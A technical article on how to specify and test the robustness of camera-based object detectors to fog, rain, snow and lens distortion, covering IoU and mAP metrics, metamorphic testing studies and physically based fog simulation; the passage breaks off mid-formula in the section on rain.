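# Tolerance criteria for object detection under changed weather and lens distortion

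## Object detectors, cameras and the idea of a tolerance

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a camera image and lists the objects in it, each with a position and a label. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles. Researchers have also built them to find runways from a landing aircraft, apples in orchards and pigs on farms. Developers train a detector on images that people have labelled. It is then used on new images, some of them taken in fog or rain or through a different lens, and its output changes when the images do. A tolerance criterion specifies the range of image changes the detector must withstand and the largest difference in its output that is still acceptable.

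### What a detector puts out

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the general format of a detector's output. Each detection has a rectangular bounding box, given by the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners. It also has an objectness score between 0 and 1 for whether an object is present, and a probability for each possible class, such as pedestrian, car or bicycle. The confidence score is the objectness score multiplied by the probability of the most likely class.

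Before filtering, a network can produce thousands of boxes for one image, many of them on the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression deletes the less confident of any two boxes that overlap too much. A second filter removes every box that scores below a preset confidence threshold. The braking or landing system receives only the remaining boxes.

The confidence score is a poor estimate of the probability that a detection is correct. Zouzou and colleagues note that it often over- or understates the real uncertainty and has no statistical guarantee, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the detector is right four times in five. The threshold is still applied to this score, so a small drop can cause a detection to be rejected.

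### How researchers score it

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, the boxes and labels from human annotators that are treated as correct. They measure how well two boxes match with intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

An error of a few pixels lowers IoU sharply when the person is far away. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety argument for an automatic emergency brake, uses a simulated camera of 752 by 480 pixels with a 45-degree view. A person 1.7 m tall at 40 m appears about 38 pixels high and perhaps 14 wide. That is about half the area below which an object is classed as small in COCO, a public set of annotated everyday photographs used for testing in many detector papers. The COCO threshold is 32 × 32 pixels, according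 to the metrics table in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. Shifting the pedestrian's box four pixels sideways lowers the IoU to 10/18, or 0.56, and shifting it five lowers it to 9/19, or 0.47, which is below the usual pass mark of 0.5. The same five-pixel shift on a car 100 pixels wide would leave an IoU of 0.90.

*A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) describes the common procedure for matching detections to ground-truth boxes. The scorer goes through the detections from most to least confident and compares each one with the unmatched ground-truth box that gives the highest IoU. If the IoU is at least 0.5, the two are matched and the detection is a hit. Any detection left unmatched is a false alarm, and any ground-truth box left unmatched is a miss. The pedestrian box that slid five pixels therefore counts as two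 errors, a false alarm and a miss.

Precision is the share of detections that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector hit. Suppose a test set holds three pedestrians and the detector outputs four boxes, which from most to least confident are a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit. After two boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 2/3. After four, precision is 3/4 and recall is 1. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. One common method estimates it by averaging precision at 11 recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), using the best precision available at that recall or any higher one. In this example, precision is 1 at seven levels and 0.75 at four, so average precision is 10/11, or about 0.91. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes. mAP@50 uses an IoU pass mark of 0.5, while COCO's main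 score, mAP@50:95, averages over ten pass marks from 0.50 to 0.95, so detectors with tighter boxes score higher. Papers usually report mAP on a scale of 0 to 100.

mAP depends on the order of the confidence scores and hardly at all on their size. If fog halved every score and left the boxes unchanged, mAP would stay the same (unless some scores fell below the small cut-off that many evaluations apply), but a car with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would miss every pedestrian. Its engineers could lower the threshold, but *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) explains that this typically raises recall and reduces precision. A tolerance for a deployed detector therefore has to refer to the threshold it runs with.

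### From the scene to the pixels

Weather and lenses affect light at different points on its path from the street to the detector. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) trace this path in *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle cameras and defences against them.

Light emitted or reflected by objects in the scene crosses the air before it reaches the camera. Much of the image degradation from fog, rain and snow happens here, because droplets and flakes scatter the light and distant objects lose contrast. Weather can also affect the lens itself. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists raindrops that cover part of the view and condensation on the lens, alongside the loss of contrast in fog.

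In many cars the light then passes through the windscreen. For decades manufacturers accepted a windscreen if a driver could see well enough through it, but a camera is not a human observer, as Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023) point out in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*. They also show that the glass and the camera lens form one optical system. A supplier who measures only the glass's modulation transfer function (the share of contrast that survives at each level of fine detail) therefore cannot tell how sharp the final image will be. Lenses differ between models and, because of manufacturing, between copies of the same model. A lens can blur the image by spreading each point of light into a small patch, called the point spread function. It can also distort the image, so that straight lines curve and objects shift.

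The image sensor sits behind the lens. It is a grid of light-sensitive elements that cannot tell colours apart, so it needs a mosaic of tiny filters, typically with one red, one blue and two green filters in every block of four, though car makers also use mosaics with clear elements. The sensor turns the light into numbers, and an image signal processor turns the numbers into a picture. According to Secci and Ceccarelli's *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), this processor fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, sharpens, corrects lens distortion and colour fringes, and compresses the result. Developers mostly tune these steps for good-looking pictures and then leave the settings fixed. According to *AdaptiveISP* (2024), such settings are not the best ones for detection and do worse when the scene changes.

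Software at the end of the path also uses the incoming images to adjust exposure and gain, so real fog can alter the camera's settings as well as the light that reaches it. A program that adds fog to a finished picture bypasses this whole process.

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) sort the causes by whether they change the brightness and colour of pixels, their position, or both. Fog changes brightness and colour but leaves the pedestrian at the same place in the image, so the box should stay there too. A lens with different distortion moves the pedestrian in the image, so the box should move as well.

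A change in weather or optics can produce a domain shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) gives the example of a network trained on images from a camera on a car's roof and then used with a camera behind the windscreen. Even in clear weather, the optical errors of the glass alone can significantly worsen the network's performance.

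### Accuracy, natural change and attack

People use "robust" loosely, and it helps to separate three questions: how often the detector is right on ordinary images; how well it performs when weather, optics or wear change the images; and how well it performs when somebody alters the scene or the image to fool it. The EU's AI Act separates them too. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, one paragraph requires providers of high-risk systems to declare levels of accuracy, the next calls for resilience to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and a third deals with attackers. The text sets no figures for any of them.

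A change that makes a detector more accurate on ordinary photographs can make it less accurate in bad weather. In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested more than 100 detectors on 6,782 web images that show COCO's objects in unusual forms. Of these images, 961 show rain, snow, fog or other difficult weather, and the rest are paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handicrafts. Replacing one component of a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, with a more advanced design raised its mAP on ordinary photographs from 37.4 to 38.0 but lowered it on the weather images from 25.1 to 23.8. Detectors that are more accurate on ordinary images do generally score higher on the unusual ones. The trend line through 11 classic detectors gains about 0.45 points on the unusual images for each point on ordinary ones, but individual detectors differ from that line by several points.

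Attacks differ from weather because an opponent chooses the change. Kühr and colleagues describe stickers on objects, images projected onto a surface, and strong lights that blind the camera. Hardening a detector against such attacks can reduce its accuracy on other images. In the COCO-O tests, a detector trained to resist attacks scored 31.0 on ordinary photographs and 13.7 on the unusual images, while the undefended version scored 42.0 and 18.7. The loss on unusual images is roughly what the trend line would predict from the loss on ordinary ones, so the hardening seems to have brought neither a special weakness to natural change nor any protection against it. This result covers one defence on one type of detector, which is too little to generalise from.

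Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) observe in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that earlier methods for testing and verifying robustness covered only a small neighbourhood around each image, where changes are almost invisible to people. A detector can therefore pass all of these checks and still fail in fog that any driver would notice.

### The two parts of a tolerance criterion

In clear air, the detector puts a box in the right place around the same pedestrian at 40 m, with a confidence of 0.86. Adding thin fog to the image, with a visibility of 200 m (roughly the distance at which a dark object fades from sight), lowers the confidence to 0.64 and shifts the box two pixels sideways, so its IoU with the clear-air box is 0.75. Thick fog with a visibility of 60 m lowers the confidence to 0.41 and shifts the box four pixels, for an IoU of 0.56. These numbers are invented but not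 unusual. Is the detector robust to fog?

| Fog it must withstand | What still counts as close enough | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility 200 m | Confidence at least 0.5, IoU at least 0.5 | Pass |
| Visibility 200 m | Confidence at least 0.5, IoU at least 0.8 | Fail |
| Visibility 60 m | Confidence at least 0.5, IoU at least 0.5 | Fail |
| Visibility 60 m | Confidence at least 0.3, IoU at least 0.5 | Pass |

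The detector and the images are the same in all four rows. The first column is the input range, here cut down to a single strength of fog, and the second is the output tolerance. Until someone states both, "robust to fog" cannot be true or false. (The table compares the foggy result with the clear-air result and needs no ground truth. Software testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation.)

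Somebody has to choose the range of inputs a detector should tolerate, because average accuracy shows little sign of a natural limit at which detectors suddenly break. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested three detectors from the YOLO family and RT-DETR on COCO images with increasingly severe artificial damage, and the mAP of all four declined as severity rose.

Safety engineers often write the two parts separately. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) includes, as examples, a performance requirement that the system locate a feature to within 5 pixels and a robustness requirement that it identify a person regardless of pose. Shahbeigi and colleagues object to this separation, rightly given the table above. They would attach a list of conditions to every performance requirement. For example, when the car is 50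 m from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, under all the listed conditions.

Listing the conditions a detector must tolerate is hard. One such list sorts camera problems into five groups, from manufacturing variation to the windscreen, with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 feasible combinations within them. Combining the groups would give more than 80 million situations, and the list does not yet include fog or rain. Some of its severity levels are also circular. A lens scratch counts as "low" if the detector can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection, so a detector required to withstand only "low" scratches will always pass. Input ranges need descriptions that do not depend on the detector, such as metres of visibility or the size of the scratch.

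Windscreen manufacturers cannot readily derive tolerances for their glass because nobody has quantitative limits for the neural networks. In theory, Wolf and colleagues write, engineers would find the working limits of the vision algorithm and derive from them how far a windscreen may deviate from its design.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* sets numerical tolerances for its detector's output. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, and must place those within 80 m to within 50 cm of their true position. The input is limited to simulated scenes in clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead, no dirt on the sensors and at most one pedestrian. This limit was chosen to make a complete safety argument possible, but it leaves the braking system with no stated tolerance for fog. The position requirement can also accept boxes that an ordinary mAP evaluation would count as misses. At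 40 m, a sideways error of 50 cm is about 11 pixels in the SMIRK camera, and a box that far off the 14-pixel-wide pedestrian has an IoU of only 0.12.

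## When two detection results count as close enough

Robustness requirements for detectors share a general form. Let f be the detector, x an image and T(x, θ) the same image after a transformation of strength θ, such as fog with a given visibility. For every θ in the input range,

D( f(T(x, θ)), expected output ) ≤ ε

where D is a distance between two outputs and ε is the output tolerance. To use the formula, engineers have to decide what output to expect on the changed image, how to measure the distance between two lists of labelled boxes, and how large ε may be.

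### Outputs that should stay and outputs that should move

A transformation need not affect all of a detector's outputs in the same way. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay et al., 2020) calls an output invariant if it should stay the same when the image changes, and equivariant if it should change in step with the image. If a transformation moves a pedestrian 30 pixels to the right, the box should move by the same amount, so its position is equivariant. Its size and the label "pedestrian" are invariant, as is the set of detected objects, because the detector should neither lose an object nor add one. Noise should leave every output unchanged, and so should fog as long as the objects remain visible.

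For an invariant output, the expected output is f(x), the detector's output on the original image. For an equivariant output, it is f(x) after the same transformation that was applied to the image. Running the detector and then moving the box should give the same result as moving the image and then running the detector.

The same output can be invariant under one transformation and equivariant under another. In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested traffic-light detectors with twelve transformations. They expected the output to stay the same under rain, snow, fog, lens flare, wrong exposure and motion blur. They also recoloured red lights green, which should change the class label, and shifted lights sideways by the width of their box, which should change the coordinates but not the label.

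Hu and colleagues define a robustness requirement by specifying a formal transformation, a range for its parameters, and whether each output is invariant or equivariant. They include no tolerance ε, so their requirement, read literally, means that a box may not move by even one pixel when noise is added, and no real detector would meet it.

### Testing without the right answer

The correct output of many programs is hard to work out, which software testers call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking whether several outputs relate to each other as they should. If a program p adds two numbers, then p(a, b) must equal p(a, 0) + p(b, 0), and a tester can check this without knowing the correct sum.

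*Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of two or more inputs and their outputs. The tester runs the program on an existing input and on a transformed version of it, then checks the relation. The program has a fault if the relation fails, but it may still be wrong if the relation holds, since the relation covers only part of what a correct program must do. Comparing a detector's boxes with and without fog, as in the earlier pedestrian example, is a test of this kind. A tester can also strengthen the transformation until the relation first fails, as Pettersen and Zhu do with weather effects.

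### DeepTest and the relaxed steering rule

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied this method to three neural networks that had done well in a public self-driving competition. These networks compute a steering angle from camera images and do not detect objects. The angle is on a scale from −1 to 1, where the ends stand for 25 degrees to either side. The team added fog and rain with Photoshop filters and also blurred, rotated, shifted and brightened the images.

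The simplest relation would demand the same angle with and without fog. Tian and colleagues rejected it because a road image has no single correct steering angle, and a car can safely steer slightly more or less. Exact equality would report many harmless differences as errors, while a very loose relation would let real errors through. They settled on this rule:

(label − prediction on the transformed image)² ≤ λ · MSE

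The label is the human-provided angle for the original image. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between label and prediction over all the original images. The factor λ sets how far the error on a transformed image may exceed the network's usual error. The number of errors they reported, summed over the three networks, depends heavily on it:

| λ | Errors with fog | Errors with rain |
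|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 2 | 6,503 | 2,650 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

Fog produces about one and a half times as many errors as rain at λ = 1 and 44 times as many at λ = 10. Even the totals for a single λ should be interpreted carefully, because one network can account for most of the errors. At λ = 5, Rambo accounts for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog errors, and Chauffeur accounts for 650 of the 741 rain errors.

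The paper gives an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur. If that figure is on the scale from −1 to 1, setting λ = 5 allows a squared error of 0.30, which is an error of 0.55, or about 14 degrees of steering. For the Epoch network, with an MSE of 0.10, it allows nearly 18 degrees, so the less accurate network gets the larger tolerance. That makes some sense in a tool for finding errors that fog adds to a network's usual ones, but it would be a strange safety requirement.

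The authors also reviewed the reports at λ = 5 by hand. Of 6,339 reported errors across all transformations, they judged 130, or 2%, to be false alarms. This low rate is reassuring, but the review does not show how many real errors stayed under the limit.

A strongly rotated image may require a different steering angle. For rotation and similar changes, Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors only at settings where the network's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. They did not apply this filter to fog or rain. The filter can discard harmless changes that the network handles badly, as well as changes that alter the correct steering angle.

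Although DeepTest is a metamorphic testing tool, its rule requires human labels for the original images. The foggy images don't need to be labelled separately.

### Comparing two lists of boxes

A detection result is a list of boxes, and two lists may differ in length. The tester therefore can't just subtract one result from the other, as with steering angles, but first has to decide which box in one list belongs to which box in the other.

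*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) computes the IoU of every box detected in one version of an image with every box detected in another, and sets values of 0.5 or less to zero. A standard assignment algorithm then picks the pairs with the highest total IoU, using each box at most once. In the paper's example, two versions have two boxes each, which overlap with IoUs of 0.56 and 0.60, so the agreement score is the mean, 0.58. A third version has only one box, which overlaps a box in the second version with an IoU of 0.59, so the score for those two versions is 0.59. The score rises slightly even though a box is missing, because the mean covers only matched pairs. A tolerance for a detector therefore has to count unmatched boxes too.

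An unmatched box from the original image is a lost detection, and an unmatched box from the changed image is a new one. A matched pair can differ in class label, in position and size, and in confidence. *SETA* (2026), a method for tracing faults in systems with several AI components, uses separate yes-or-no relations for box overlap, confidence and class label. Separate checks seem wise for driving, where losing a pedestrian detection can lead to a collision and gaining one can cause needless braking.

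The number of differences between two detection results depends on how their boxes are matched. A cyclist relabelled as a pedestrian counts as one lost and one new detection if only boxes with the same label can match, but as one class change if boxes are matched by position alone. Changes in confidence matter mainly near the confidence threshold, where even a small drop can remove a detection.

Some researchers compare detection results without matching individual objects. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) describes a search for the smallest image change with the largest effect on the output. For one of the models, the effect is the difference in the number of objects per class. If one object is lost and a new one of the same class appears elsewhere in the image, the two changes cancel out.

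### Equality criteria in practice

The following studies all needed a rule for when two detection results are close enough, and they used different ones. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, inserted an extra object into a photograph and checked that the detector still found everything else. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTest*, did this with cars, for systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner. Lu and colleagues altered the weather, the camera effects or the traffic lights, while Spieker and Gotlieb blurred, flipped, recoloured, rotated and sheared whole images. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, added small patches of colour to pictures of laptops in which a robot has to find the screws.

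| Work | Reference for the comparison | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Su (MetaOD) | Detector's own output on the original | mAP of 100% at an IoU limit such as 0.5 |
| Gao and colleagues (MultiTest) | Own output on the original, plus the known box of the inserted car | Soft criterion based on average precision, IoU limit 0.5 |
| Lu and colleagues (TigAug) | Own output on the original, changed in step where necessary | Criterion based on mAP over IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95, with no figure for the permitted drop |
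| Spieker and Gotlieb (Tetraband) | Human labels, changed in step where necessary | The image's mAP falls by no more than 0.05 |
| Isaku and colleagues (PROBE) | Confidence on the original; human labels for the boxes | Confidence and IoU each change by no more than 0.05 |

Wang and Su chose mAP because boxes drift slightly from one prediction to the next, so requiring exact equality would fail almost every test. Their tool treats the output on the original photograph as ground truth and ignores the inserted object. It made 292,206 test images for eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and 38,345 of the images (13%) failed. In the failures they inspected by hand, Wang and Su found only lost or falsely detected objects, with no wrong labels or badly placed boxes.

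A detector can reach an mAP of 100% and still produce false alarms, because false alarms ranked below every correct detection of a class do not reduce that class's average precision. A phantom pedestrian lowers the score only if the detector ranks it above at least one real match. New detections often have low confidence, so a criterion that requires 100% mAP can miss many of them.

Gao and colleagues also count individual errors. A missed object is one that no predicted box touches, a false detection is a box that touches no real object, and a location error is an overlap above 0 but at most 0.5. A box that covers a tenth of a car is therefore a location error, whereas mAP would record both a miss and a false alarm. To leave out trivial faults, Gao and colleagues count errors only when the system's confidence is above 0.5. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*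 (2025) applies the soft criterion to vehicles that share their sensor data and adds a relation for deleted objects.

Spieker and Gotlieb's limit of 0.05 is about a tenth of their detector's average mAP. When applied to single images, it is stricter on those with few objects. Suppose an image shows one person, and the detector finds that person and nothing else. The average precision at each of the ten IoU thresholds is either 1 or 0, so the image's mAP can only change in steps of 0.1, and the image fails the test if the box slips below a single threshold. If an image shows thirty people and the detector finds them all at first, it can later miss one completely and the image still passes, because the mAP falls by only about 0.03.

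Isaku and colleagues classify a change in confidence or IoU as minor up to 0.01, small up to 0.05, moderate up to 0.10 and large beyond that. Only moderate and large changes count as violations. They applied these bands to altered images on which the detector made no outright error. A model trained only on black screws violated the confidence limit in 17.8% of cases and the location limit in 10.5%. For a model whose training images also included screw fixtures, the figures were about 1% and 0.02%. They say experts in each application should set the bands.

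Their location measure can miss a shift in the box, though, because it is the difference between two IoUs, each taken against the label. If an object is 80 pixels wide, and the detected box is 8 pixels too far left in the original image and 8 pixels too far right in the altered one, both IoUs are 0.82. The measured change is then zero, even though the box has moved 16 pixels.

### Why one IoU limit treats near and distant objects differently

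Suppose a box of width w keeps its size and slides sideways by s pixels, as the distant pedestrian's box did in the SMIRK example. The two boxes share a strip of width w − s and together cover a width of w + s. Their height cancels out, so

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

If a box 80 pixels wide shifts sideways by 8 pixels, its IoU with the original box is 72/88, or 0.82. The same shift gives a box 20 pixels wide an IoU of 12/28, or 0.43, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 allows shifts of up to a third of the box's width, which is almost 27 pixels for the wide box and less than 7 for the narrow one. The strictest COCO threshold, 0.95, allows shifts of about a fortieth of the width, or 2 pixels for the wide box and half a pixel for the narrow one.

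In practice, the single limit is strict for distant objects and lax for near ones, the reverse of what a driver would want. Blur and the pixel grid can displace the edges of a box by a few pixels whatever the size of the object, so distant cars fail first. One could defend the limit because it allows the same physical error at any distance, since a third of a car's width is about 60 cm whether the car is 10 m or 100 m away. But an error of 60 cm matters more for a car just ahead than for one far down the road. When Gao and colleagues' search picks test cases, it gives more weight to a missed object or false detection the closer it is to the vehicle, because it could lead to a collision or an emergency stop.

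### Agreement with an earlier answer is not correctness

The main objection to comparing a detector with itself is that its earlier result may be wrong. If a detector misses a pedestrian in clear air, it satisfies the relation by missing them again in fog and violates it by finding them.

In a demonstration, Hu and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a street photograph and ran the detector YOLOv4 on both versions. With the noise, the detector mislabelled a sign as a traffic light, but it also found a car that it had missed in the original. They count both differences as evidence that the detector is not robust.

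Manoharan and colleagues use a simple model to show that agreement alone cannot distinguish a good detector from a terrible one. Suppose an image contains one object, and the detector is right on each altered version with probability p, independently of the others. Two versions agree if the detector is right on both or wrong on both, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.82 for both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. Manoharan and colleagues also prove that among detectors that are right more than half the time, the results of a more accurate detector agree more often. However, real errors are not independent. A pedestrian in dark clothes is hard to detect in every version of the image, and a detector that misses them every time is perfectly consistent. To limit this, their actual score gives zero to a pair of versions without any boxes, but a box that is wrong in the same way each time still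 earns full marks.

They then tested how well agreement tracks accuracy, using 1,000 labelled images from KITTI, a public set of street scenes. They made nine mild variations of each image, changing brightness, contrast, blur, noise and colour, and compared detectors in pairs. For three pairs, the detector that agreed better with itself also had the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on 89% to 95% of the images where both measures showed a clear difference. For a pair with one barely trained and one well-trained detector, the figure was 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Clear differences occurred on only 13% to 22% of the images. Simpler signals that also need no labels, such as average confidence, did about as well as guessing. Self-agreement is therefore useful for monitoring a detector on the road, where there are no labels. However, the result is too weak to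 justify accepting a detector, and the variations did not include fog or rain.

The objection has a good reply when the goal is to find faults. If the fog has not changed the right answer and the detector gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong. The car that YOLOv4 found only in the noisy image exposed a miss in the clean one, which the detector's developers would want to know about. The relation cannot show which answer is wrong, though, or reveal an error that both answers share.

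Deciding which of two detection results is wrong requires labels. An original image's labels also hold for the altered version as long as the object is still visible, so the engineer can compare the detector's output with the truth directly, as DeepTest's rule does for steering. The detector is then not penalized for correcting an earlier mistake, provided the rule counts only changes for the worse. The rule in the laptop study uses absolute differences, so a rise in confidence from 0.60 to 0.75 on a correctly detected screw counts as a large violation. Hu and colleagues (2022) set separate requirements for preserving correct answers and for preserving predictions. Comparing a detector's two results with each other makes most sense for unlabelled images. Spieker and Gotlieb give this as their reason for ignoring whether an image classifier's original answer was right when they tested it.

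### A limit for each image or for the average

Lu and colleagues report that their transformations reduced the detectors' mAP by 39.8% on average, measured against human labels. Ranking two detectors by such an average can put them in the wrong order, which is a reason not to base a tolerance on it, such as a maximum drop of 15%.

Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 images with one pedestrian each, and in clear air both find every pedestrian with almost perfect boxes, giving an mAP of 100. In fog, detector A still finds everyone, but its boxes shift slightly and their IoU falls to 0.87. That meets eight of COCO's ten IoU thresholds, so its mAP is 80. Detector B misses ten pedestrians in fog but its other ninety boxes are unchanged, so its mAP is 90. The 15% limit on the drop in mAP rejects detector A and accepts detector B. If each image must instead have an IoU of at least 0.5, detector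 A has no violations and detector B has ten.

When limits apply to each image, a large test set will nearly always contain some violations. Even the best of the eight detectors in the MetaOD experiments failed on 10.5% of its test images, so a rule that allowed no failures would have rejected all eight. The engineer therefore has to set a permitted share of violations alongside ε, and decide how to measure that share. If it is a share of images, a street with thirty pedestrians counts the same as a street with one.

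## How fog, rain and snow are added to test images

A fog test needs two pictures of the same street that differ only in the weather. Nobody can photograph such a pair in moving traffic, and collections of real bad-weather images rarely record how bad the weather was. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* that driving datasets mark a picture as rainy or not without giving the amount of rain. Testers therefore take a clear photograph with labelled boxes and add computed weather to it, usually leaving the boxes unchanged.

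### Fog as a function of distance

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera. They also scatter daylight towards the camera, which lays a pale veil over the object. Koschmieder's law, the standard optical model for fog, combines the two effects for each pixel:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

J is the pixel's brightness in the clear image, and I is its brightness in fog. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera from a distance of d metres, and the attenuation coefficient β sets how thick the fog is.

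Two surfaces at the same distance get the same veil, so subtracting one brightness from the other cancels it: I₁ − I₂ = t · (J₁ − J₂). Therefore, t is also the share of contrast that remains. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which t falls to 5%, which gives β = 2.996/V.

For a visibility of 100 m, β is about 0.030 per metre. An object at 50 m keeps about 22% of its contrast, and one at 20 m keeps about 55%. If a pedestrian at 50 m wears a coat of brightness 0.1 in front of a wall of brightness 0.5, fog of brightness 0.8 changes the coat to 0.64 and the wall to 0.73. The difference between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.09.

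The fraction of contrast that remains, t, equals 0.05^(d/V), so it depends only on the ratio of distance d to visibility V. The pedestrian at 40 m in the earlier example keeps 55% of the contrast when visibility is 200 m and 14% when it is 60 m.

The model assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that A is the same across the image. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) uses this model and notes that a constant A is generally valid only by day. At night, street lamps and headlights light the fog unevenly.

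### Finding the distances and the colour

To add fog, the program needs the distance of each pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not record. Sakaridis and colleagues used street scenes taken with two cameras side by side and estimated depth from the small differences between the two images. Depth maps made this way have holes and large errors. To correct these, the program splits the picture into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and fits a plane to the depths in each reliable patch. Each unreliable patch then gets the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour. Any remaining errors cause flaws in the fog, which is why *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) uses computer-generated streets with exact depths.

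Clear2Fog, which Mohamed and Huang (2026) present in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, needs only one photograph and a visibility in metres. A neural network estimates the distances. Within 120 m, its average error was 15%, compared with 5% for a method that fills the gaps between laser measurements. Mohamed and Huang still chose the network because the laser-based method placed parts of the sky 40 to 50 m away, where they would show through the fog. If the network overestimates an object's distance by 15%, fog with a nominal visibility of 100 m affects that object like fog with a visibility of 87 m.

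The program also has to choose A, the colour and brightness of the fog. If it takes A from a clear sky, the fog comes out blue, although real fog droplets scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang measured more than 2,000 real daytime fog images and restricted A to a neutral grey with a brightness between 0.64 and 0.86.

A sunny photograph keeps its hard shadows when fog is added, so the result does not look much like real fog. For their high-quality set, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the 550 of 3,475 images that were overcast and in which the program had estimated the atmospheric light, A, from actual sky.

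If the original boxes stay in the ground truth, a detector can be marked down in thick fog for missing objects that the image no longer shows. Mohamed and Huang's thickest fog has a visibility of 50 m, at which an object 100 m away keeps 0.25% of its contrast. Even a black object against a white background would then differ from it by less than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

### Filters that ignore distance

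Many robustness tests use simpler filters from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built it for image classifiers, which name what a picture shows without locating it. It has 15 types of image damage, each at five levels of severity. The weather types are snow, frost, fog and brightness, but not rain.

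The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of the code. The fog filter generates a random cloud pattern, multiplies it by a constant c, adds it to the picture and scales the sum back to the original range. If the brightest pixel has the value 1, every part of the picture keeps 1/(1 + c) of its contrast, whatever its distance. Koschmieder's law gives the visibility at which an object would keep the same contrast in real fog:

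| Level | Contrast kept | Matching visibility, object at 20 m | Matching visibility, object at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 65 m | 327 m |
| 2 | 33% | 55 m | 273 m |
| 3 | 29% | 48 m | 239 m |
| 4 | 29% | 48 m | 239 m |
| 5 | 25% | 43 m | 216 m |

At level 1, the fog filter leaves objects 40% of their contrast at any distance. For a pedestrian 20 m away, this matches real fog with a visibility of 65 m, but in such fog a car at 100 m would keep only 1%. An even overlay therefore removes too much contrast from near objects or too little from distant ones, and usually both. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in the texture of the clouds. The filter's constants also depend on image size, so level 1 leaves 71% of the contrast in an image 64 pixels wide.

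The snow filter turns random noise into flakes by enlarging it, keeping only the bright spots and smearing them in one direction. It then whitens the picture and adds the flakes twice, the second time upside down. The enlargement factor is 3 at level 1, 4.5 at level 4 and 2.5 at level 5. An extra filter called spatter puts water on the picture at levels 1 to 3 and brown mud at levels 4 and 5.

These oddities matter less when the aim is to compare models, as it was for Hendrycks and Dietterich. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports that detectors' average scores on such flat filters correlate very strongly with their average scores on filters that use depth, and recommends the flat ones as a less demanding way to rank detectors. It lists fog among the exceptions that may still need a depth-based filter. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) provides a depth-based fog filter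 that uses the optical model above.

*CD-COCO* (2023) adds fog to COCO images by blending in photographs of fog taken against a black background. It blends the fog in proportion to depth because an even layer looked unrealistic. It divides each depth by the maximum depth, so the fog's visibility cannot be stated in metres.

### Rain in the air, on the glass and on the road

Falling rain adds streaks and a thin veil to an image, drops on the lens or windscreen distort what lies behind them, wet roads create reflections, and clouds reduce the light. Most tools simulate only some of these effects.

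Tremblay and colleagues start from a rainfall rate between 5 and 200 mm per hour. Most drops are too small or too far away to fill a pixel. For KITTI's camera, standing still in rain of 50 mm/h, only 1.24% of drops do. The rest act together like thin fog, with a transmission of

t = exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

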